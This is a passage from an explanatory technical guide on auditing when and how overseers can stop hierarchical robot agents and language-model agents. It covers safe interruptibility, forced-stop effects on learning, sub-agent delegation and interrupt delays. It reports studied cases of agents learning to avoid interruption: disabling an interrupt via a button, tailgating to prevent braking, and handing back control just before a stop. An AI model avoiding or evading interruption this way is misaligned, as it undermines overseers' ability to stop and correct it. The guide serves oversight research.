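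This test is still needed when subroutines have written preconditions. Piriyakulkij and colleagues have a language model choose which earlier goal must be complete before a new subroutine starts. In the can example, the next skill failed even though "holding the can" was true. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) proposes a better hand-back condition, which requires the current skill to be complete and the robot to be ready for the specific skill that follows.

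### Whether a safe stop can start everywhere

None of these papers tests a subroutine for stopping safely, so this last check is a design inference. If every other subroutine may be unavailable, an overseer needs at least one that is always available. For the warehouse robot, this subroutine might slow the wheels, lower any load and hold position.

The designer should use a fixed rule that lets this subroutine start in every state. A learned classifier could exclude it from states where it failed early in training, and a learned interest function could reduce its probability to almost zero, because stopping earns no task reward. The one-step option in deep skill chaining can also start anywhere, but it isn't a substitute because it picks the action that best serves the task.

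A safe stop may be allowed to start and still fail, so the auditor should trigger one partway through each of the other subroutines, and after timeouts and errors. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% in conditions like those of the trials. Any state where the stop fails needs its own solution. For example, a robot carrying a heavy box on a ramp may have to reach level ground before it can stop safely, or the designers may have to keep it off ramps when it is loaded.

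The auditor also has to check what can follow the safe stop. If the safe stop hands control back to the upper level as soon as the robot is still, the upper level may restart the job that the overseer has just stopped. Only the overseer should be able to end the safe stop.

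## Testing what a forced stop does to behaviour and learning

A robot that stops safely can still leave a half-finished task in a dangerous state. If the agent is still learning, the stop may also change what it does weeks later. An agent can handle one of these effects well and the other badly, so the auditor should test them separately.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Suppose the warehouse robot is putting a box on a high shelf when an order to stop arrives. The best response depends on how far it has got:

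| Position of the box | If all movement stops at once | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| On the floor, not yet gripped | Nothing can fall | Stop at once |
| In the air | The box falls if the arm loses power | Lower the box, then stop |
| Half on the shelf | The box tips if the gripper opens | Finish the push, then stop |
| On the shelf, arm withdrawing | Nothing can fall | Stop at once |

If someone's hand is between the box and the shelf, the robot should stop immediately instead of finishing the push. The overseer therefore needs one order that halts the robot immediately and another that stops it at the next safe point, within a time limit.

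The auditor can build this table for a real system by stopping each subroutine at every tenth step in a simulator. For each stop, the auditor records where the objects are, how long a person would need to put things right, and which subroutines could start from there.

Research on takeovers, surveyed in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), offers some guidance on timing. In HIL-SERL, a human operator decides when to intervene, doing so frequently early in training and less as the robot improves. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a state is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, with thresholds that depend on how many interventions the operator can provide. Nobody has shown that either approach detects every unsafe state. A late takeover may save the object but come after a dangerous contact, while a trigger that is too sensitive leaves the robot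 few chances to learn the limits of what it can do.

These triggers respond to how badly a run is going, but a stop can also cause problems when the run is going well. A box half on the shelf may be exactly where it should be and still be in a bad position for a stop. Choosing a good moment therefore also requires estimating the state in which the stop would leave the robot and the objects around it. Some methods that Luo and colleagues describe come close to this by keeping the robot in states from which it can probably return to a safe starting point. Luo and colleagues also warn that restoring earlier software can't repair a crushed object.

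Even a well-timed takeover may fail if the person can't control the robot well enough. *BORA* (2026) tested human corrections to a robot hand during a twisting task. The correction worked in only 6 of 20 attempts when the hand copied the operator's finger movements directly, probably because the robot's thumb differs from a human one. It worked in all 20 when the operator indicated the rotation and a small learned policy coordinated the fingers. An auditor should therefore have the people who will oversee the robot try to recover from each state in the table.

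### Learning as if stops would not recur

A forced stop becomes part of the agent's experience if training continues, but once training has finished, it can't change the agent's policy unless the developer later trains on the logs.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. This lowers the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay inside, although carrying boxes is the more important job.

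Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, instead of as part of the task. If π is the agent's ordinary policy and π_INT is the policy it follows when interrupted, such as holding still, the interruption operator combines them:

INT(π)(a | s) = θI(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) · π(a | s)

I(s) is 1 in states where the overseer signals an interruption and 0 in states with no such signal, but it can also take values in between. The number θ caps the probability that the agent obeys. With I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its ordinary policy otherwise.

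An agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 while the ordinary policy still becomes, in the long run, as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such an agent learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

Two standard learning methods differ on this point. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, each moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

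- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest Q of any action in s′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × the Q of the action the agent actually takes in s′

If an overseer forces a poor action in s′, this lowers the Sarsa target but not the Q-learning target. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, one route passes through a state where interruptions happen. That route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. The alternative is worth 1.8. Q-learning settles on the first route and Sarsa on the second. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy, even when the overseer forces a different one.

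The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state, so θ has to stay below 1 during learning. If an overseer always stopped the robot at the same door, the robot could never learn what lies beyond it.

One of the paper's schedules sets θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would have a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a stop on its hundredth visit and a one-in-a-hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. Those rates are unacceptable for an emergency button. The schedule covers the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt at every step. When stops are only occasional, the agent has many other visits to explore. A developer should make the button work every time and accept that the theorem may not apply in states where people always press it.

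Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether some learning methods, such as those that adjust a policy directly, can be made safely interruptible. Option-critic agents adjust their internal policies and stopping rules this way, so an auditor can't assume that the result for Q-learning applies to them.

### The 2017 gridworld test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a small test. An agent must reach a goal through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption. After a million training steps, A2C, an agent that learns from its own current behaviour as Sarsa does, took the longer route. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicts.

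The Rainbow result depended on which action the update used when an interruption replaced the agent's action. The update had to use the action the agent carried out, not the one it had proposed, and the researchers had to change their implementation to do this. An auditor should therefore log both actions and check which one the update uses.

The test is now mainly of historical interest. The survey by Luo and colleagues still cites the 2016 results on Q-learning and Sarsa, but the recent robot research it covers focuses more on how to learn from a takeover without rewarding the mistake that caused it.

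### When one learner sees another's interruptions

Two learners can each be safely interruptible on their own and still learn from each other's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking might cause a collision. Braking delays both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which keeps Adam from braking.

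The paper's definition requires that interruptions not change what an agent learns from a given state and action. Q-learning agents that explore enough meet this requirement if they observe every agent's actions, but not if they observe only their own.

Interrupting one agent can change the rewards another agent learns from. Suppose two agents each earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same action, 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. The second agent prefers action 1 and picks action 0 only when exploring, in 5% of steps, so action 0 earns the first agent 0.05 on average. If interruptions force the second agent to choose action 1 in 90% of steps, that average falls to 0.005. The first agent can't tell that interruptions caused the drop.

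El Mhamdi and colleagues flag every step in which any agent was interrupted and leave those steps out of training. This works because, in their model, an interruption doesn't depend on the outcome of the step. If people interrupt only after seeing a bad outcome, deleting those steps teaches the agent that the bad outcome never happens.

### Learning to anticipate a stop

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, take the opposite approach. They treat stops as evidence of what people dislike. In their model, each action adds a hidden cost, and the probability of a stop rises with the total cost C:

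P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

With b = 4, the chance of a stop at each step is about 2% when C is 0, 27% when C is 3, and 50% when C is 4. The agent sees only whether a stop occurs, so it estimates the costs from steps with and without stops. It then gives less weight to rewards it would probably be stopped before reaching.

In a driving game, coins on the road stood for things a passenger disliked but the reward left out. Agents that learned what the passenger disliked scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.9 for agents that received a fixed penalty for each stop and 5.3 for agents that ignored stops. In a second test, the stops came from a model trained on 512 examples in which five people had ended a ride because of continual discomfort. The scores were 8.3, 7.4 and 4.9 in the same order, but they varied enough between training runs that the first two are hard to tell apart. The scores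 measure reward, so they don't show how often passengers had to intervene.

The two approaches suit different kinds of stop. The robot should not learn to undervalue carrying boxes because it was stopped for rain or routine maintenance. But a passenger who stops a car because it brakes too hard wants it to brake more gently.

Safely interruptible agents and agents that learn from stops both have drawbacks. A safely interruptible robot doesn't learn to avoid being stopped, so it will keep going out in the rain and someone will have to keep fetching it. It may also start a long lift just before a scheduled shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong say that planned stops, for which the agent should prepare, may need a completely different solution. An agent that learns from stops can learn the wrong thing. If the only overseer works in the front aisle, stops will happen only there, and the agent may learn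 to avoid the aisle instead of the behaviour that led to the stops.

A developer could use both approaches by recording the reason for each stop and training only on the stops that express an objection. The auditor needs to know which approach the developer intended before deciding whether a change in behaviour is a fault.

### How a stop changes a subroutine's value

None of the work described so far proves that an agent with subroutines is safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong note that their interruption scheme resembles an option, but the agents in their theorems choose single actions. The theorem on the agent's own interruption rule covers switches that raise estimated value, but an overseer's stop may lower it.

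The closest result comes from Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy*. Their method lets an agent end its runs by one rule while learning the values that would result from another. They proved that, on average, its updates move the agent's values towards the correct ones for the second rule, whatever the first rule is. Convergence from individual samples remains unproved, although the method worked in their experiments. An overseer's stops could count as part of the first rule if they depend only on the state and the running subroutine, but the paper doesn't discuss overseers.

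An invented example shows why this separation matters. A delivery subroutine takes four steps and earns a reward of 10 on the last. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 at the start. The alternative, sorting, is worth 7, so the upper level should choose delivery.

Now suppose an overseer stops half of all deliveries after two steps, for reasons unrelated to how they are going. Continuing from there would be worth 9. Delivery can't restart in that state, and the best other subroutine is worth 5. The upper level has a sample with two steps and no reward, and the update has to fill in the rest:

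| How the update treats the stop | Value from a stopped run | Average over all runs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an interruption: adds the value of continuing | 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 | 7.29 | Delivery |
| As the subroutine's own ending: adds the value of choosing afresh | 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 | 5.67 | Sorting |
| As the end of the task: adds nothing | 0 | 3.65 | Sorting |

Only the first treatment gives the value that delivery would have without stops. It needs a good estimate of the value of continuing, and only runs that the overseer allows to continue can provide one. If delivery could restart where it stopped, choosing again would also be worth 9, and the second treatment would be correct too.

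The second treatment, which treats forced stops as endings, can also change the stopping rule. One step into a delivery, the true value of continuing is 8.1. If choosing again there is worth 6.5, the option advantage is +1.6 and training lowers β. The second treatment reduces the estimated value of continuing to 6.3, so the advantage becomes −0.2 and training raises β. The subroutine then learns to hand back control one step before the place where the overseer usually intervenes.

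Deleting stopped runs gives the right answer here because the stops are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose instead that one delivery in five would drop the box and earn nothing, and the overseer stops exactly those. The true value of delivery without stops is 0.8 × 7.29 = 5.83, which is less than the value of sorting. Deleting the stopped runs leaves only successful deliveries, so the estimate returns to 7.29.

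Counting idle steps can also introduce a bias. If the robot stands still for 20 steps and training counts them, discounting multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

### When a person finishes the job

A rescue can make a failing subroutine look good. If a person takes over just before the robot would drop the box, and then completes the delivery, the log records a reward of 10. Training may credit that reward to the actions that made the rescue necessary.

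*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this by crediting the outcome only to the robot's actions after the last takeover ends. The person's actions serve as demonstrations. On its own, this rule neither rewards nor penalizes the original mistake.

*Q-OIL* (2026), which deals with a related problem, adds a bonus to human corrections so that the robot will explore them. With a single value estimate, the bonus would also raise the value of the actions that triggered the takeover. The method therefore keeps a second estimate, trained only on the task reward, and uses it to value what comes next.

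An auditor should check which of these rules the training code applies and whether the log records who controlled each step. Without that record, the upper level can't distinguish a subroutine's own success from one that depended on a rescue.

### Training matched agents with and without stops

A training experiment can show whether a likely bias found by reading the code changes behaviour. No standard version of this test exists, so the following design is an inference from the research above.

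The auditor starts from one saved agent and makes three groups of copies:

1. The first group trains without stops.
2. The second group trains with stops at random moments.
3. The third group trains with equally many stops, all in one place, such as a particular aisle.

The third group matters because stops spread evenly over the map may lower every route's value by a similar amount and leave the agent's choices unchanged. Starting from the same saved agent keeps the subroutines comparable. If the agents trained from scratch, subroutine 1 in one agent might correspond to subroutine 3 in another.

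All groups should take the same number of steps under their own control. Otherwise, the stopped agents get less practice, which could explain any difference between groups. Even with equal steps, stops may slow learning by making runs shorter. The method Harutyunyan and colleagues tested in their 2017 experiments learned more efficiently from longer runs.

After training, the auditor freezes every agent and tests it from the same starting states, first without stops and then with them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests. It measures reward and success without the intervening expert, then measures how often the expert intervenes. For subroutines, the auditor also compares:

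- β, calculated for every agent in the same set of states, because agents that take different routes visit different ones;
- the distribution of holding times for each subroutine;
- how often each agent enters the aisle where the stops took place.

The number of agents matters more than the number of episodes, because training runs can differ widely. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is 16 × (σ/d)², where σ is the standard deviation between agents and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If agents' average holding times have a standard deviation of 5 steps, detecting a difference of 4 steps takes 25 agents per group.

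The pattern of differences suggests where to look in the code:

| Difference from the agents without stops | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| β is higher just before the aisle, and runs there are shorter | The update treats stops as the subroutine's own endings |
| β is similar, but the agent avoids the aisle | Stops lower the upper level's value for that route |
| The agent enters the aisle more often | Training credits human rescues to the subroutine |
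| Routes are similar, but success is lower everywhere | Stops have slowed learning |

The auditor can confirm a suspected cause by changing that part of the update and retraining. If a forced stop is not meant to affect what the agent learns, the difference should then shrink or disappear.

If the developer wants the agent to learn from stops, the auditor should instead check that it learns the right lesson. For example, the overseer could stop the robot whenever it carries a box too fast in aisle 3. The robot has learned something about speed if it later slows down in aisle 5 as well, but only something about the place if it merely avoids aisle 3.

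## Applying the audit to language-model agents

A language-model agent works by writing text, some of which requests a tool such as a search engine or a command line. A program runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. Many agents can also delegate. A parent agent, often called an orchestrator, writes instructions for a sub-agent, which does the task in a separate conversation and sends back a final message. Most of the audit's terms have a counterpart here:

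| Term in the audit | Counterpart in a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Subroutine | A delegated task |
| Upper level | The parent agent |
| Hand-back | The sub-agent's final message |
| Primitive step | One tool call |
| Timer | A limit on steps or running time |
| Outside stopping point | A permission prompt, or a user's interrupt |

Mapping the stopping points, measuring holding times and forcing stops carry over with little change. The auditor should measure holding times in minutes as well as steps, because one tool call can take a second or an hour. Predicting drift carries over only if the developer trains the decision to return and shows the auditor how. Starting conditions matter less, since a parent can usually delegate any task at any time, but the auditor should check what a replacement sub-agent knows when it starts.

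### Waiting for a sub-agent to finish

Delegation usually follows a call-and-return pattern. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as one in which the orchestrator sets a sub-agent's goal, tools and budget at the start and can change them only after the sub-agent submits a result or runs out of time. Even then, to change them the orchestrator must create a new sub-agent, and it loses the old one's work in progress.

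They derive a limit on how often a correction can arrive in time. Suppose a sub-agent needs at least H steps to work coherently, a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, and a correction helps only within δ steps of the problem. The orchestrator can then correct at most δ/H of problems in time, because only those that arise in the last δ steps of the run are recent enough. For a 40-step task and a 5-step window, the limit is one problem in eight.

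In their own system, a sub-agent can pause at any point and ask the orchestrator to change its task, background information, tools or budget. It then resumes with its history intact. When the researchers withdrew tools at random during runs, these sub-agents recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. The researchers also had the orchestrator check every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks improved recovery but added overhead, and could disrupt the work enough to lower overall success.

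A sub-agent can easily notice a missing tool, but other problems take longer to notice, as one of the paper's examples shows. A sub-agent had to find Greenland's estimated population for 2020 in an old version of a Wikipedia page. After its second search returned a figure for the wrong year, it kept searching and didn't ask for help until entry 27 of its log. The orchestrator then gave it a tool for reading old versions, and the sub-agent found the answer with its next action.

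A sub-agent that doesn't recognize a problem won't pause, so an overseer still needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the sub-agent's judgement.

### Where the mapping fails

The options framework assumes that one subroutine runs at a time, but sub-agents often run in parallel. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an orchestrator launched three to five sub-agents at once, each with its own files, and supervised other work while they ran. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to launch as many as 100 sub-agents. The reward included terms for working in parallel and for finishing, so an auditor should check how those terms affect the number of sub-agents and when they return.

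When sub-agents run in parallel, frequent hand-backs can hide long waits. Suppose five sub-agents are each at a random point in a 10-minute run. On average, the first to finish sends its final message after 1.7 minutes, but an overseer who needs all five waits 8.3 minutes. An auditor should therefore report the wait for each sub-agent and the wait for all of them.

The mapping also fails when nothing marks the end of a subtask. An agent working alone in one long conversation may go from reading code to editing it to testing it without recording a boundary. Inferring the boundaries is unreliable, so it is better to count only the returns that the program records. Even when boundaries are recorded, delegated tasks come from open-ended instructions rather than a fixed list of subroutines, so the auditor has to group similar tasks, such as searches or test runs, to compare holding times.

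### Training a model to keep or replace its subgoal

In *HiPER*, the model marks its own subgoal boundaries by writing KEEP or SWITCH at every turn, followed by its current subgoal and an action. The probability it gives to SWITCH acts as the termination function β, so an auditor with access to the model can log it at every turn.

Training compares two value estimates in the current state: the value of choosing a new subgoal, V_high, and the value of continuing with the old one, V_low. The learning signal for the decision is

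(q − β)(V_high − V_low)

where q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept its subgoal. Suppose β is 0.2 and switching is worth 0.5 more than keeping. If the model switches, the signal is 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4, which makes SWITCH more likely. If it keeps the subgoal, the signal is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, which makes KEEP less likely. Both outcomes push β upwards.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER agents succeeded in 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier method reached 90.8% and 75.2%. Part of the gain may come from the subgoal format, because just asking for subgoals in the prompt also improved the earlier method in tests with a smaller model.

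The reward includes a penalty for every turn on which the model writes KEEP, the reverse of a deliberation cost. The researchers added it to encourage exploration and to stop the model from pursuing one subgoal for a whole episode. On ALFWorld, the smaller model succeeded in 76.6% of tasks without the penalty and in 90.9% to 95.3% with it, depending on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.3 per turn worked best, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

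The penalty did not cause termination collapse, a possible failure in which the model sets a new subgoal at every turn. Switching became more frequent early in training and then levelled off. The paper plots this trend and prints three complete episodes, in which the model pursued a total of eight subgoals over 22 turns, an average of 2.75 turns each. These episodes are selected examples, so they give only a rough idea of how long the model keeps a subgoal.

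They also show why an auditor should read the subgoals as well as the labels. In the WebShop episode, the model wrote SWITCH at the third turn, but its new subgoal, to find a bright aqua dress shirt of a certain size and price, was nearly the old one in a different order. An auditor who counted only SWITCH labels would record a change of goal, although the agent was still looking for the same shirt.

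A SWITCH returns control to the same model that was already acting, so an overseer benefits only if the surrounding program lets someone intervene at that point. The program could, for example, replace the subgoal in the next prompt, though the model might then write SWITCH and drop the replacement.

### Training a model to branch and return

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained a model to split off subtasks for itself by calling a "branch" tool to start each one and a "return" tool to end it. When the model calls "return", the program removes the branch's intermediate steps from the model's working text and keeps only a short message about the outcome. This saves space, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

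With a reward only for solving the task, the model often failed to return. It finished a subtask and then carried on with later work in the same branch. Sun and colleagues added three penalties:

- −1 on text in the main conversation once it fills more than half the available space, except in turns that start a branch;
- −0.2 on all of a branch's text if a second model judges that the branch went beyond its subtask;
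- −1 on turns with a failed tool call.

These were the results on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems:

| Training | Problems solved | Runs finished within the space limit | Branches that kept to their subtask | Branches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49.2% | 78.1% | 47.3% | 3.05 |
| Reward for solving the task | 56.4% | 61.2% | 41.9% | 3.80 |
| The same, with the penalties | 58.0% | 96.2% | 75.4% | 5.90 |

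Training with only the reward for success produced most of the improvement in problems solved, but it made branches less likely to keep to their subtasks. An auditor who looked only at the success rate would miss the second effect. The penalties also made branches more frequent, from about one for every 24 tool calls before training to one for every 16.

More frequent returns should help an overseer, but the returned message may leave out something important. The second model judges a branch from its instructions and final message, so a branch that did extra work could escape the penalty if its message left that work out. The auditor should have the developer keep the full text of every branch, including the steps that the program removes from the model's view.

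### Taking over when an agent repeats itself

Control can also pass to another model when an agent gets stuck. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) combines a language model with Jev, a fast, cheap model that scores the available actions without writing out any reasoning. Jev acts by default, and a program counts how often it has taken each action in each observed state. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same state, the program blocks that action and the language model takes over for at most two actions before Jev resumes.

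In one household task, Jev kept opening, closing and examining a microwave with a tomato inside, although the task was to cool the tomato first. The language model took over, opened the microwave and removed the tomato, and Jev finished the task at step 34. On its own, Jev reached the 100-step limit without finishing. Averaged over seven language models, takeovers raised success from 78% to 99% in ALFWorld, from 39% to 99% in a navigation game and from 54% to 84% in a cooking game.

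The timing of the takeovers seems to matter. When the language model took over at random moments for about the same total number of actions, success was 74% in the navigation game, compared with 99% for takeovers triggered by repetition. But the random takeovers lasted only one action each, which may explain some of the difference.

The evidence for a two-action limit is weaker. In a test, agents succeeded on 52 of 60 tasks with a limit of one action, 53 with two and 50 with three. The limit guarantees a quick hand-back, but the program returns control without checking whether Jev can now make progress.

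Repetition is also a late warning. In the cooking game, GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action but only 83 when it took over from Jev. In all 17 losses, Jev had done something irreversible before the takeover. The trigger would probably also have missed the Greenland problem, because the sub-agent kept changing its search terms. A loop detector gives an overseer a useful extra stopping point, but irreversible actions need a check before they happen.

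### How long deployed agents run

The best public field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. The study measured how long turns last. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when control returns to the user because the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. These figures cover interactive sessions up to February 2026 and may understate current running times.

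The rare long turns matter more than one would expect from the median. Suppose, to simplify, that 999 turns in 1,000 last 45 seconds and one lasts 45 minutes. By the waiting-time formula, someone who arrives at a random moment would wait an average of 98 seconds for the turn to end, compared with about 23 seconds if every turn lasted 45 seconds.

Users can also interrupt an agent rather than wait for it to stop. Anthropic found that new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Use of full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That shift replaces an automatic stop with one that depends on the user paying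 attention.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The commonest reasons on each side were different:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
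| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Only 11% of the agent's own stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. To check this, an auditor could sample turns that users interrupted and count those in which the agent should have paused on its own.

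People may not be watching at all when agents work in the background. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes orchestrators that work continuously through a queue of tasks, with people stepping in only when something fails. Anthropic's interrupt rates may not hold for such systems.

Published figures on task length don't measure unattended running time either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates estimates by METR, an evaluation organization, of the length of tasks that models can complete. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that METR scores a task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it. A model may finish the same task much sooner. Anthropic makes the same point about an earlier METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude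 Opus 4.5. At the time, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. An auditor who needs a holding time has to take it from the agent's own log.

### A sample audit

In this invented example, a user asks a coding agent to move an online shop to a new database. The parent agent delegates the work to two sub-agents:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user gives the parent the task |
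| 2 | The parent starts A, to update the code, and B, to copy the data, and waits for both |
| 8 | B asks to overwrite a test database, and the user approves within seconds |
| 10–30 | B runs a single command that copies the data |
| 12 | A sends its final message |
| 36 | B sends its final message, and the parent resumes |
| 40 | The parent reports to the user |

The log contains four returns in 40 minutes: B's question, the two final messages and the parent's report. That averages one every ten minutes, but the map of stopping points gives a less reassuring picture:

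| What can intervene | When it takes effect | What it stops | Who chooses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's final message | When A finishes | A | The parent, but only after B has finished |
| B's final message | When B finishes | B | The parent |
| B's permission prompt | Before B overwrites data | B | The user |
| A message typed by the user | When the parent next acts | Nothing that is already running | The parent |
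| The interrupt key | For each agent, after its current tool call | All three agents | The user |

The parent does nothing between minutes 2 and 36. If the user types a correction at minute 3, the parent reads it 33 minutes later. A's final message at minute 12 doesn't help, because the parent is still waiting for B.

With time in minutes instead of steps, the waiting-time formula becomes the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the total time. For a typed message, this is 34² / (2 × 40), or about 14 minutes, if the parent reads messages immediately when it is active. The other waits follow in the same way:

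| Correction sent at a random moment | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Typed message | 14 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Typed message, if the parent resumes after each final message | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Interrupt key, until all three agents have stopped | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

The copying command makes the interrupt key slow. The command is one primitive step in B's step count, so a 20-minute wait would still meet a limit of "one step".

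The permission prompt gives the user a chance to redirect B at minute 8. If the user corrects B only at prompts and final messages, the average wait during B's run is about 12 minutes. With automatic approval, the average rises to 17 minutes, so the auditor should record the approval setting alongside the holding times.

Suppose the auditor has decided that a correction must take effect within five minutes, based on how quickly a mistake could do serious damage. All three ways of sending a correction take longer. The developer could have the parent check for messages every minute while it waits, and let it stop either sub-agent. The program should also run long commands in the background, where the interrupt key can end them immediately.

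The auditor should then repeat the task several times on test data, sending a correction or pressing the key at different moments. The record should show when each agent's actions change and whether the copying command has stopped, because a command can keep running on another computer after the agent that started it has stopped.

A stop halfway through the copying also leaves the test database partly filled. The auditor should resume B and check whether it detects the incomplete copy, then repeat the test with a new sub-agent in B's place. Without B's history, the new sub-agent may treat the partly filled database as a finished copy unless the parent tells it about the interruption.
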